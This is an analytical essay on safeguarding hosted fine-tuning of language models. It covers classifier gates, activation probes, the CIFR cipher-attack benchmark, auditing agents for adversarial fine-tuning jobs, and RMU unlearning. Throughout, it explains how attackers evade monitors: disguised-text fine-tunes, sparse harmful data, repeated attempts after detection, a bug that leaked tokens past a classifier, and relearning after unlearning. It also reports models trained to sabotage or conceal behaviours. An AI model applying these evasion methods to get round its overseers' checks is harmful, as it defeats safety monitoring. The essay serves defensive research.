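These results do not transfer directly to a fine-tuned model. The tests covered classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and later models, whereas Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs Bedrock, lists one Claude model that customers can fine-tune there, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024 (*Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*). In 2024, Bedrock was the only managed service that offered fine-tuning for Claude, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) claims that the company's fine-tuning technique preserves the model's low risk of harmful outputs, but gives no measurements. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, however, names fine-tuning as a form of access that may make safeguards "more difficult to enforce" and requires a senior official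 to review such access before the company offers it.

Hosting a customized model ensures that the classifier gate stays attached to it, but not that the gate can still interpret the model's outputs or that its thresholds still suit the customer's traffic.

A provider can put the same text classifier in front of every customized model it serves and improve it without retraining any of them. In a test described in Anthropic's safeguards report, the company took attacks from the first half of its red-teaming data, had a language model write variations on them, and trained a new classifier on the result. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, though Anthropic says deployment can add days.

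Keeping a classifier attached to a model still depends on the provider's software and policies. During the first red-teaming program, an apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic also exempts some vetted customers from its classifiers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes a single model sold under two names with different safeguards, and only approved customers can buy the less restricted version. A provider that lets such customers fine-tune has to decide which safeguards the fine-tuned model gets, and whether approval for one use covers a model fine-tuned for another.

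### Making sense of what the model writes

A classifier can block only the harm it recognizes, and its training examples resemble the prompts and answers of ordinary models. Customers fine-tune models to make them write differently. Even an honest company may want answers in its own abbreviations and record formats, which are missing from those examples. The exchange classifier can use the prompt as context, but its input doesn't include the fine-tuning data that changed how the model writes.

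Researchers who tested Anthropic's approach reported in March 2026 that text classifiers alone are not enough to stop an adversary with fine-tuning access. Davies, Winsor and colleagues argue more generally in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) that any defense that judges training examples or answers one at a time has a basic limit.

A text classifier is still useful despite both findings. It stops customers who ask openly, protects an honest company's model from that company's own users, and forces a determined adversary to do more work, some of which other checks might detect. But the findings mean that red-teaming results for an ordinary Claude model can't be cited as evidence about a customized one.

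Fine-tuning also weakens the $p^N$ argument. That argument assumes each question is an independent obstacle, so an attacker who succeeds six times in ten will almost certainly fail somewhere in a long process. But a change to the weights affects every later answer. If the classifier can't interpret one answer, it will probably fail on the next one too, and the attacker may then be almost as likely to succeed at all ten steps as at one.

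### Thresholds and the customer's traffic

Even if a classifier scores the customized model's exchanges accurately, its threshold may be wrong for that model. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their text classifiers to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ordinary users and a chatbot. A company that fine-tunes a model for protein research sends very different traffic.

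The difference can be large. In Anthropic's safeguards report, the false-positive rate on GPQA-bio, a set of graduate-level biology questions, was 17.9 percent, and it rose to 21.5 percent after the quick retraining described above. These figures come from an earlier classifier tested on hard exam questions, so they don't predict the rate a laboratory would see with the 2026 system. But Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

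A low average can easily hide this. If a share $q$ of all traffic is advanced biology, the overall refusal rate is

$$r = (1-q)\,r_{\text{other}} + q\,r_{\text{bio}} .$$

Suppose one query in a thousand is about advanced biology and the filter wrongly refuses 20 percent of those. Those refusals add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate, which fits within 0.05 percent. For a customer who asks only about advanced biology, $q$ is 1 and the filter wrongly refuses one query in five.

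The provider could raise the threshold for this customer, but it would then let more harmful answers through on a model that the customer has trained in biology. It could instead add more harmless biology to the classifier's training data, which Anthropic expects to help. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1* reports the company's claim that the biology safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce 85 percent fewer false positives on harmless medical queries than the original safeguards on Fable 5. The third option is to vet the customer and remove the filter, but the provider would then be relying on the customer's trustworthiness and password security instead of a technical safeguard.

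Anthropic has also made false alarms less disruptive by sending the query to a different model. RTTNews' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that some sensitive queries to Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and that Fable 5's restrictions take effect in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That figure is not comparable with the 0.05 percent, because a session can contain many queries. Rerouting would help a fine-tuning customer less, because the substitute model would lack the customization they paid for.

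### Activations, or many samples together

Both findings about text classifiers and fine-tuning are reasons why the provider should use more than the text of a single sample. It can look at the model's activations, or at many samples together.

The March 2026 research found that activation probes can substantially improve protection. A plausible reason is that a model has to process a subject internally to answer correctly, whatever form the answer takes. Anthropic likewise argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. But that argument is about attackers who can only write prompts, and a fine-tuning customer's training changes the representations that the probe reads. The provider could train a new probe for every customized model. Each probe would take little compute to run, but the provider would first have to pass a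 large set of labeled examples through that model. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* uses a benchmark to test how well monitors work on fine-tuned models.

Davies and colleagues recommend research on "multi-point" defenses, which consider many samples at once. Simple statistics shows why this could work. Suppose a monitor gives each sample a score, that scores vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that misuse shifts the average by a small amount $\delta$. Over $n$ independent samples, the shift measured in standard errors is

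$$z = \frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma} .$$

If $\delta$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, a single sample gives a $z$ of 0.1, which is practically no evidence. With 1,000 samples, $z$ is about 3.2, which would rarely happen by chance.

The calculation assumes that the provider knows which score to average and that files from honest customers resemble one another. The second assumption is doubtful, because customers fine-tune when they want something unusual. A file of legal summaries or protein data will differ from the average file in many ways that are consistent across its examples. A monitor that flags every consistent difference would flag most of the service's customers, so a person or an automated system has to examine the whole job and work out what the differences are for.

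A multi-point defense also needs access to the samples over time, but many companies want the provider to keep none of their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise for ordinary API traffic. Some misuse, such as the use of stolen passwords, is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior, so Anthropic plans to store the data this requires in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. With fine-tuning, the samples are easier to gather because they are already in one file. On Bedrock, though, Anthropic promises that this file stays within the customer's AWS environment, so any review of the whole file would have to happen there.

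## A benchmark of monitors on fine-tuned models

In August 2025, *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* introduced CIFR (the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark), which tests whether monitors can catch harmful use of fine-tuned models without blocking honest use. The researchers report that an activation probe detects over 99 percent of harmful prompts, even on models trained to read and write in ciphers. How far a provider can rely on that figure depends on what the benchmark measured and on whether a probe trained on some fine-tuned models works on a new customer's model.

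The researchers treat the provider's task as a constrained optimization problem: detect as much harmful use as possible, subject to keeping the service useful for legitimate customers. For a monitor $m$, one can write this as

$$\max_m \ \text{TPR}(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FPR}(m) \le \alpha .$$

TPR, the true-positive rate or detection rate, is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags. FPR is the false-positive rate, and $\alpha$ is the highest FPR the provider will accept. Without this limit, a monitor could detect all harm by flagging everything. The attacker can choose the training file and settings such as the learning rate.

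### Honest and harmful customers

The researchers acted as both kinds of customer. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on each dataset.

The results cover six benign fine-tunes: two on general chat, two on proteins, one on conversations with GPT-4, and one on Platypus, a dataset not listed in the benchmark's description. They also cover 57 distillations, one for each subject in MMLU, a widely used exam-style test. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

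To represent malicious customers, the researchers fine-tuned seven models to disguise harmful content. They needed a large base model because smaller ones reasoned poorly with disguised text, so the problem may grow as models improve. They dropped two disguises that were too elaborate for the model to learn, but they expect future models to learn harder ones.

To test generalization, the researchers kept some fine-tunes out of the probe's training data. The benign ones were one protein model and the fine-tunes on the GPT-4 conversations and on MMLU. The harmful ones used three kinds of disguise, two similar to kinds in the training data and one from a different family. The test prompts also differed from the training prompts.

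Each benign model gets two sets of test prompts. One covers its intended job, such as predicting what a protein does. The other comes from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, because someone can misuse a model that an honest company fine-tuned. The harmful models get only disguised harmful prompts. The researchers did not define harmless use of a harmful model, which matters for interpreting the scores.

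### Four monitors

The simplest monitor in the comparison is OpenAI's Moderation API, which has no information about how the fine-tuned model will interpret the text.

An unmodified language model can interpret text better. The researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet from October 2024. They told it to look for disguised messages, gave it examples, and asked it to classify what it read as safe or unsafe, choosing unsafe when in doubt. No customer has influenced this model, but it also lacks the training that taught the customized model its disguise, so it may not be able to interpret the messages.

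The fine-tuned model does understand the disguise, and the researchers also asked it to judge its own inputs. But the same weights then produce both the answer and the verdict, so training that makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests may also make it more willing to call them safe. This could happen by accident, or a malicious customer could choose training data to undermine the verdict. CIFR's harmful models were not trained to defeat the monitor, so their scores measure how well self-judgement works when nobody tries to corrupt it.

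An activation probe combines some of the advantages of both. It reads the activations of the model that understands the disguise, but the provider trains the probe and the customer can't change it. CIFR's probe has the same linear form as Anthropic's, but it reads a single layer, and only at the last token of the text:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h_\ell(x) + b\big)$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ for the text $x$, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The researchers used layer 32, though most of the middle layers worked nearly as well. The provider can block a prompt whose score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, or set two thresholds and send prompts that score between them to a reviewer.

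A single probe served all the fine-tuned models. It learned from the activations of four benign and four harmful ones.

### Detection and false positives

The table summarizes the published scores. The averages give each of the seven harmful models equal weight.

| Monitor | Average detection on harmful models | Lowest detection | Accuracy on benign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifier | 0.03% | 0% | 65.9–99.8% |
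| Unmodified model | 89.5% | 45.8% | 83.0–99.7% |
| Fine-tuned model judging itself | 96.4% | 87.4% | 86.0–99.9% |
| Activation probe | 99.4% | 96.8% | 99.6–100% |

The moderation classifier detected almost nothing, because disguised text contains nothing it would recognize as harmful.

The unmodified model caught every message in five of the seven disguises but only 80.7 and 45.8 percent in the other two. Its average is a poor guide to security because an attacker needs only one disguise that works. The fine-tuned models caught more in those two, at 88.5 and 87.4 percent. Both monitors had explicit instructions to reject disguised messages, which should have given them an advantage over the probe.

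*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a later attempt to get more reliable information out of the customized model. It uses an add-on set of weights that makes a fine-tuned model report what it has learned. On nine models built with the same kind of procedure as CIFR's harmful ones, the method identified the hidden behavior in 57.8 percent of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine. This is a respectable result, because the add-on's training included no disguised text. The success rate is too low for a monitor that has to judge every request, but the method might help a provider decide which customized models need closer inspection.

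The probe's average of 99.4 percent supports the claim of over 99 percent detection, but that average includes four kinds of disguise from the probe's training data. On the three held-out kinds, the probe detected 96.8, 99.3 and 99.5 percent, an average of 98.5 percent. This average is still much better than the other monitors' worst scores.

Its false-positive rate is harder to pin down. The researchers call it "low to moderate" and plot it in graphs, where the probe has fewer false positives than the other monitors at every detection rate. The results table gives only accuracy, and on the benign models this mixes harmless prompts with harmful ones. If $A$ is the accuracy, $h$ the share of harmless prompts in the test, and FNR the share of harmful prompts that the monitor misses, then

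$$1 - A = h \cdot \text{FPR} + (1-h)\cdot \text{FNR}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{FPR} \le \frac{1-A}{h}.$$

The probe's lowest accuracy on a benign model was 99.6 percent. Its false-positive rate on that model was therefore at most 0.8 percent if half the test prompts were harmless, or at most 4 percent if a tenth were.

The test was also easy because the prompts it used on the benign protein models were either ordinary protein questions or harmful requests from AdvBench's general list. A biology company's filter has to separate harmless biology from dangerous biology, which is a much finer distinction.

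The other problem is that the benchmark leaves harmless use of the harmful models undefined. All its disguised prompts were harmful, so a probe could have scored well on them by detecting disguise, or some trace of the harmful training, rather than harm. The probe's high accuracy on the benign models is partly reassuring, because their tests include harmful requests in plain language and protein data that doesn't look like ordinary text. But the probe might still block traffic from an honest company whose model uses a private notation.

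### Does a probe carry over to the next customer's model?

The results on held-out models support the researchers' conclusion that the probe tracks features of the model's computation that persist through fine-tuning. They also found that the signal is highly redundant. After fitting one probe, they removed the direction it had used from the activations, fitted another probe to what remained, and repeated this 500 times. The first 100 directions each separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, and some signal remained until about the 300th.

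The redundancy suggests that fine-tuning would have to change a lot to erase the signal. But a single probe uses only one direction and could miss harm that appears along others. The redundancy could also arise because the harmful and harmless prompts differ in many ways besides harm, in which case many directions would separate them.

CIFR also shows that the probe did poorly on held-out disguises when it was trained only on plain text. Adding one family of disguises to the training data improved it dramatically, and adding more families improved it further. This suggests that a provider has to build some abused models of its own before its probe will work on models abused by others.

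*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, April 2026) reported a more optimistic result. He, Sel and colleagues trained probes on the base model alone and applied them unchanged to versions fine-tuned on disguised text. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, and guessing gives 50 percent. On disguised text, the probes' AUC was about 60 percent before the fine-tuning, because the base model could not interpret the text. Afterwards it reached up to 98.85 percent, compared with 99.90 percent on plain text.

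This probe seems to respond to the meaning that the model extracts, because a probe that merely reacted to strange-looking text should have done about as well before the fine-tuning as after. It may have needed less preparation than CIFR's probe because it combines all layers instead of using only one, and because its biology training data already contained attacks that hide harmful content in other ways.

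The drop from 99.90 to 98.85 percent looks negligible, but it may not be at a strict threshold. Suppose that the scores of harmful and harmless items follow two bell curves of equal width whose centers lie $d$ widths apart. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \text{TPR at 1 percent FPR} = \Phi(d - 2.33),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under this assumption, an AUC of 99.90 percent corresponds to detecting 98 percent of harmful items at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. An AUC of 98.85 percent corresponds to detecting 81 percent. Real scores need not follow bell curves, but a provider should ask for the detection rate at the threshold it plans to use.

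Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that ordinary, well-intentioned updates often damage probes. Duan trained probes on two small open models, froze the probes, and tested them again after the models had changed. Compressing the model's weights did little harm. Fine-tuning with adapters lowered the AUC by at least 5 points in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the method. In about one case in seven, the AUC fell below 70 percent, which Duan counts as unusable.

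Probes for private information had large drops in 57 percent of all cases, while probes that separate unsafe requests from similar but safe ones had large drops in only 8 percent. Harmfulness probes, the kind closest to CIFR's, had large drops in 36 percent of all cases. Because nearly all the large drops came from fine-tuning, at least half of the fine-tuned cases must have been affected. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the median harmfulness probe lost 10 points of detection, and that figure includes the compressed models, which rarely had large drops.

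The harmfulness signal had usually moved rather than disappeared. A probe retrained on the fine-tuned model recovered about 98 percent of the lost performance in the median case. Duan also found a repair that needs no labeled examples. One runs the same prompts through the base model and the fine-tuned model, then fits a map $A$ that converts the new activations $h'_\ell$ back into the form the old ones had. The original probe then scores

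$$p(x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot A h'_\ell(x) + b\big).$$

This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The standard was lenient, since a repair counted if it restored half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 70 percent, but the harmfulness probes returned to roughly their original level. The method suits hosted fine-tuning because the provider has both models and can use its own prompts, so it needn't keep any customer data. Duan's fine-tunes were all benign, so these results don't show whether the repair also works on a model trained to disguise harmful content.

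Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found a more favorable result with heavier training. He took probes from four base models and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each, an instruction-tuned chat model and a model distilled on 800,000 examples. On XSTest, which pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that use the same alarming words, the change in AUC ranged from −1.1 to +2.7 points.

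It held up even though the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A linear probe measures activations only along $w$, so movement at right angles to $w$ doesn't affect its score. In the bell-curve picture, if rotation were the only cause of the loss, a 30-degree rotation would still leave $\cos 30^\circ$, or 87 percent, of the separation between the two groups. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98 percent.

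The two studies disagree less than they seem. Duan's most stable probes also used XSTest, so Tsatsos may have chosen a test on which probes carry over unusually well. He also chose the best layer for each probe, whereas Duan included six fixed layers regardless of how well they performed. Tsatsos also found little change on a second set of prompts, but his probes were weaker there to begin with.

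A probe's threshold may fail even where the probe still ranks prompts correctly. On base models, before any further training, Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19 to 34 percent of toxic prompts from another collection. The provider therefore has to check the threshold as well as the probe for each customized model.

All these tests also leave out determined attackers. CIFR's researchers did not train or test their probe on the kind of disguise that Davies and colleagues studied, in which no single answer is harmful. Neither CIFR's researchers nor He and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the probe and trains the model to evade it. The good results on unfamiliar disguises are therefore evidence only about attackers who target text filters, and the first public success of such probes gives attackers a reason to target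 the probes instead.

### When harmful requests are rare

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with a detection rate of 99 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent catches 99 of the harmful requests. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

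In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}} .$$

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent for half the flags in the illustration to be correct. If a monitor raises no false alarms on $n$ harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95 percent confidence level. To demonstrate a rate of 0.01 percent, the provider would therefore need to test the monitor on about 30,000 harmless prompts that resemble the customer's real traffic, without one false alarm.

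A second check can reduce false alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade for detecting cyberattack requests. The probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and passes uncertain cases to a language model. The language model handled less than 10 percent of the requests, yet the cascade missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in its Gemini models.

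On a fine-tuned model, the second check can also remove correct flags, because a language model that reads only the text may clear a disguised request that the probe caught. CIFR's unmodified model caught 45.8 percent of harmful prompts in the worst case. If such a model had to confirm every flag in the illustration, and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, only about 45 of the 99 correct flags would remain. Kramár and colleagues' design avoids some of this loss because the highest probe scores need no confirmation.

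The provider can also count flags by customer. Suppose one customer sent all 100 harmful requests, along with 900 harmless ones. The monitor would flag about 108 of those 1,000 requests, compared with about 10 for an honest customer with the same volume. Counting flags works less well for customers whose honest questions sound dangerous. He and colleagues found that their probe did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, and Tsatsos's base-model probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. A laboratory that sends 1,000 such prompts could collect 300 or 400 flags, several times as many as the malicious customer.

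## Auditing a fine-tuning job before the model is released

CIFR's monitors check individual requests, most of which arrive after the customer has the model. A provider can also investigate the whole job before handing the model over. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave this task to an auditing agent, an AI system that chooses what to examine and which tests to run. It receives the customer's training file, the base model and the fine-tuned model, and gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. With its full set of tools, the agent caught harmful jobs in 56.2 percent of audits at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

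### One audit, step by step

The agent is Claude Sonnet 4 with written instructions and no extra training. It can read the file one example at a time or ask for a summary of the whole file, which other models prepare from blocks of 100 examples. It can send the same prompt to both models and run Python code. It can also run HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, in its standard form or in a version the agent adapts to the job. Another model grades the answers.

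In the audit that Egler and colleagues describe, one of the harmful jobs had a file in which only 1 percent of the examples were harmful. An agent that read 20 random examples would have about an 18 percent chance of seeing a harmful one, but the summary tool found the harmful examples. On the standard benchmark, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 2.33 percent of the requests, which was not unusual. When the agent put the requests in the setting that the suspicious examples had trained the model for, the figure rose to 51 percent, compared with 5.33 percent for the base model in the same setting. The agent scored the job 9.

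Write $h(M, c)$ for the share of harmful requests that model $M$ answers under condition $c$, $M$ for the base model and $M_D$ for the model after training on file $D$. The audit looks for a condition under which the difference

$$\Delta(c) = h(M_D, c) - h(M, c)$$

is large. In this job it was about 46 percentage points. The file suggested which condition to try, and the base model's result showed that the condition alone would not have produced the harmful answers.

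Screening examples one at a time can't measure $\Delta(c)$, because $\Delta(c)$ depends on how all the examples together change the model. Each example may be harmless on its own, a limit Davies and colleagues identified. Testing only the finished model, as providers already do, can also miss the difference if no test question creates the condition under which it appears.

The same procedure worked on jobs that taught a model to communicate in disguised text. The agent worked out the disguise from a few training examples and used it to question both models. The base model gave a confused reply, and the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer. Egler and colleagues consider this their most promising result. Unlike CIFR's probe, the agent needs no access to the model's activations.

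### Thirteen jobs

The researchers fine-tuned eight harmful and five benign models from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, so the harmful jobs all got past its checks. Two harmful jobs made the model comply when given a particular instruction, and two used disguised text. One taught the model to write insecure code, which tends to make a model behave badly in other areas too, and another taught it to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The last two were the job with 1 percent harmful examples and a job whose data looked meaningless but came from a misaligned model.

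The benign jobs used five datasets: two for general instruction-following (Alpaca and HelpSteer), one on proteins and disease, one in Kashmiri, and one that taught insecure code for explicitly educational purposes. The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of benign ones per set, and more than 1,400 audits across all sets.

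OpenAI's Moderation API would not have helped here. It flagged no examples in most of the harmful files. The two with the most flags were built partly from HelpSteer, and the flags came from HelpSteer's ordinary text. The API flags 10.75 percent of HelpSteer even when nothing harmful has been added, so a screen based on the number of flags would have rejected an honest customer who uploaded only that dataset before it rejected most of the malicious customers.

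The table gives the detection rate for seven sets of tools at three false-positive rates.

| Tools available to the agent | No false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Reading the file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Reading and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Reading, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
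| The same, with summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, with summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the full set of tools caught almost three times as many harmful jobs as the standard benchmark, which comes closest to the tests that providers already run. Reading the training file is the most useful single tool. Only asking the model questions achieves almost nothing, because an agent that hasn't seen the file has no basis for choosing its questions.

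The middle column is less reliable than it looks because, with 100 benign audits, a false-positive rate of 1 percent means one audit. The bottom row works out to 90 harmful audits with a score of 9 or 10, of which only ten scored 10, so a single benign audit with a score of 9 can change the detection rate from 56.2 to 6.2 percent. The apparent gain from Python, from 4.2 to 56.2 percent, almost vanishes at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. It probably reflects one or two benign audits near the top of the scale more than any effect of Python. The 100 benign audits also cover only five jobs, so a provider with thousands of customers can't infer its own false-positive rate from them.

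The right-hand column is steadier and supports a more cautious conclusion. An agent that reads the file and then bases its tests of the models on what it read catches nearly 60 percent of harmful jobs. With the full set of tools, accepting five times as many false positives raises the detection rate by only about four percentage points. In the remaining 40 percent of audits of harmful jobs, the job scored no worse than some honest jobs.

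### What the agent missed

With all the tools and a threshold of 9, the agent caught each harmful job in at least some of its 20 audits. It caught the job with meaningless-looking data least often. When it flagged that job, it often did so because it had mistaken an instruction in the file for an attempt to get round safeguards, and the model gave harmful answers when the agent used that instruction. The more elaborate of the two disguises was also harder to catch, because the agent had to track word order over long passages.

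Some misses were scoring errors. In one sample report on the insecure-code job, the agent described the problem correctly and in detail but scored the job only 8. With a threshold of 9, the provider would have released the model.

Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can still frequently evade the agent. The average detection rate even understates this if the provider lets a customer try again. If each attempt has a 56.2 percent chance of detection, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts gets through is

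$$1 - 0.562^k,$$

or 68 percent for two attempts and 82 percent for three. A provider would therefore have to act against the account after the first detection, which is hard to justify when the flag might be an error.

Scores for the same job also vary from one audit to the next. To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers ran ten audits and had another agent read the results, investigate further and give the final score. When the agents could only read the file and question both models, this method caught 49.4 percent of harmful jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6 percent for a single agent with the same tools.

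### Cost and delay

A single audit with those two tools takes about 24 steps and several minutes, and costs about $1. The researchers' fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average, so the audit adds less than 1 percent. But the best results also depend on the benchmark and the summaries, which add cost and time. Ten audits and a final review would cost more than $10 at that price. Small jobs also cost much less than the average. Qi and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a job that cost less than a fifth as much as even the basic audit. A provider could charge a minimum fee to cover the audit. The delay matters little to a customer whose training takes hours.

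A provider also needs an auditor model that won't refuse the task. Egler and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 over the more capable Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to process text about weapons or openly disguised text. Such safeguards keep a model from examining the jobs of most concern, unless the provider exempts its own auditor from them. Other models did less well than Sonnet 4. With the same two tools, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6 percent of harmful jobs at a 1 percent false-positive rate, compared with 20.3 percent for Sonnet 4.

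### Conditions the agent does not try

The agent found conditional behavior because the condition was visible in the file. Egler and colleagues expect it to miss subtler triggers and disguises. An attacker could also write a file to mislead the agent. The researchers' own attempts to distract it failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. The agent also asks only single questions, so it would miss behavior that appears later in a conversation.

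All 13 jobs used supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement fine-tuning would probably be harder to audit, because its files contain fewer clues to a condition. None of the harmful jobs was designed to teach a model hazardous knowledge it lacked, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would spot such a job more easily.

Egler and colleagues suggest giving the agent tools that look inside the models, and several later methods could serve. They compare the two models directly, so they depend less on guessing the condition. *Watch the Weights* starts from the change in a weight matrix, which one can always write as a sum of simple parts:

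$$W_D - W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the size of the $k$-th part, and the vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ give its direction. The largest parts correspond to newly learned behaviors, so a provider can watch for activations along those directions without data that resembles the customer's. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each possible next token. Those probabilities can shift even on text unrelated to the new behavior, and even when the models' answers look the same.

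*CANARY* (2026) makes the stronger claim that checks on a model's output can't reliably flag a fine-tuning job when only 1 to 5 percent of its training examples are harmful. It instead looks for a trace of those examples in the model's hidden states (internal activations). The claim is plausible for tests with fixed questions. But Egler and colleagues' agent, using only the training file and the models' answers, caught a job with 1 percent harmful examples in at least some audits.

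A comparison can also find a real difference but miss the important one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman. Both comparison methods missed this and instead detected that its answers had become shorter and less detailed. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) audits a model without access to its training file by comparing its responses with its base model's on prompts for a list of candidate tasks. The method assumes that the affected task is on the list, so it can still miss a change if the auditor leaves that task out.

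### Honest jobs that look harmful

The protein job shows how hard it can be to say what counts as a false positive. Its 5,000 training examples linked protein sequences to diseases, and the agent found nothing suspicious in them. But when the agent prompted both models about a protein's potential as a weapon, the base model refused and the fine-tuned model gave an analysis. The agent scored the job 6. It also flagged the fine-tuned model for naming diseases briefly and confidently, without the base model's caveats, although the customer had trained it to give brief disease labels.

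The first finding is a real loss of safety. The second penalizes the customization itself. Both count toward the same score. Egler and colleagues label jobs harmful or benign by how they were designed, so an audit that correctly detects accidental damage can count as an error. They accept that some high scores for benign jobs were justified. They also point out that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a benign model, as it did with the model trained on Alpaca.

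Such damage is common enough that it should be measured separately. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models, many unconnected to safety research, and compared them with their base models on 1,523 safety prompts. They scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance, averaged the scores in each of 13 categories, and subtracted the base model's average. Applied to a customer's model, this method would show where it had become riskier or safer, without judging the customer's motives.

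A provider that treated the two questions separately could respond more sensibly. Evidence of intent might justify closing an account, but accidental damage calls for a repair or an extra filter. The agent recommended this for the Kashmiri model, which gave garbled replies to dangerous requests in Kashmiri but still refused them in English.

### From experiment to service

The agent could also use the add-on weights from *Introspection Adapters*, which make a model report what it has learned. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to conceal concerning behaviors, an agent with the add-on identified the behavior in 59 percent of attempts, against 53 percent with the next-best tool. Its success rate on disguised fine-tuning jobs is not comparable to the similar detection rate of Egler and colleagues' agent, because the add-on's test included no honest jobs and counted a success if any of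 five guesses was right. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the paper that the add-on has a high false-positive rate, because models without any special training tend to report behaviors they don't have. A provider could use such a report as a lead for the agent to test, but not as a reason to block a customer.

The closest published example of adoption is the audit that Anthropic performs on its own models before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The researchers had not trained the sabotaging models to hide what they did, so this test was easier than one involving a customer who wants to avoid detection.

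A fine-tuning service can't have a person review every job, but it could have one review every job that an auditing agent flags. Suppose the service receives 10,000 jobs, ten of them harmful. At Egler and colleagues' detection and false-positive rates, the agent would flag about 100 honest jobs and five or six harmful ones, and write a report on each for a reviewer to check. Reviewers could manage that many reports, but four or five harmful models would still reach their customers.

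## Unlearning with RMU and relearning from a few examples

The harmful jobs that an auditing agent misses would matter less if the base model lacked the hazardous knowledge. It is too late to filter the pretraining data of an existing model, so its provider would have to use unlearning. The best-known unlearning method for hazardous knowledge, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), appeared in March 2024 and did well in its first tests. By September, researchers had restored most of the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on ten texts about general biology.

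### A public stand-in for weapons knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented both RMU and the test that later studies have used to judge it. The test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25 percent.

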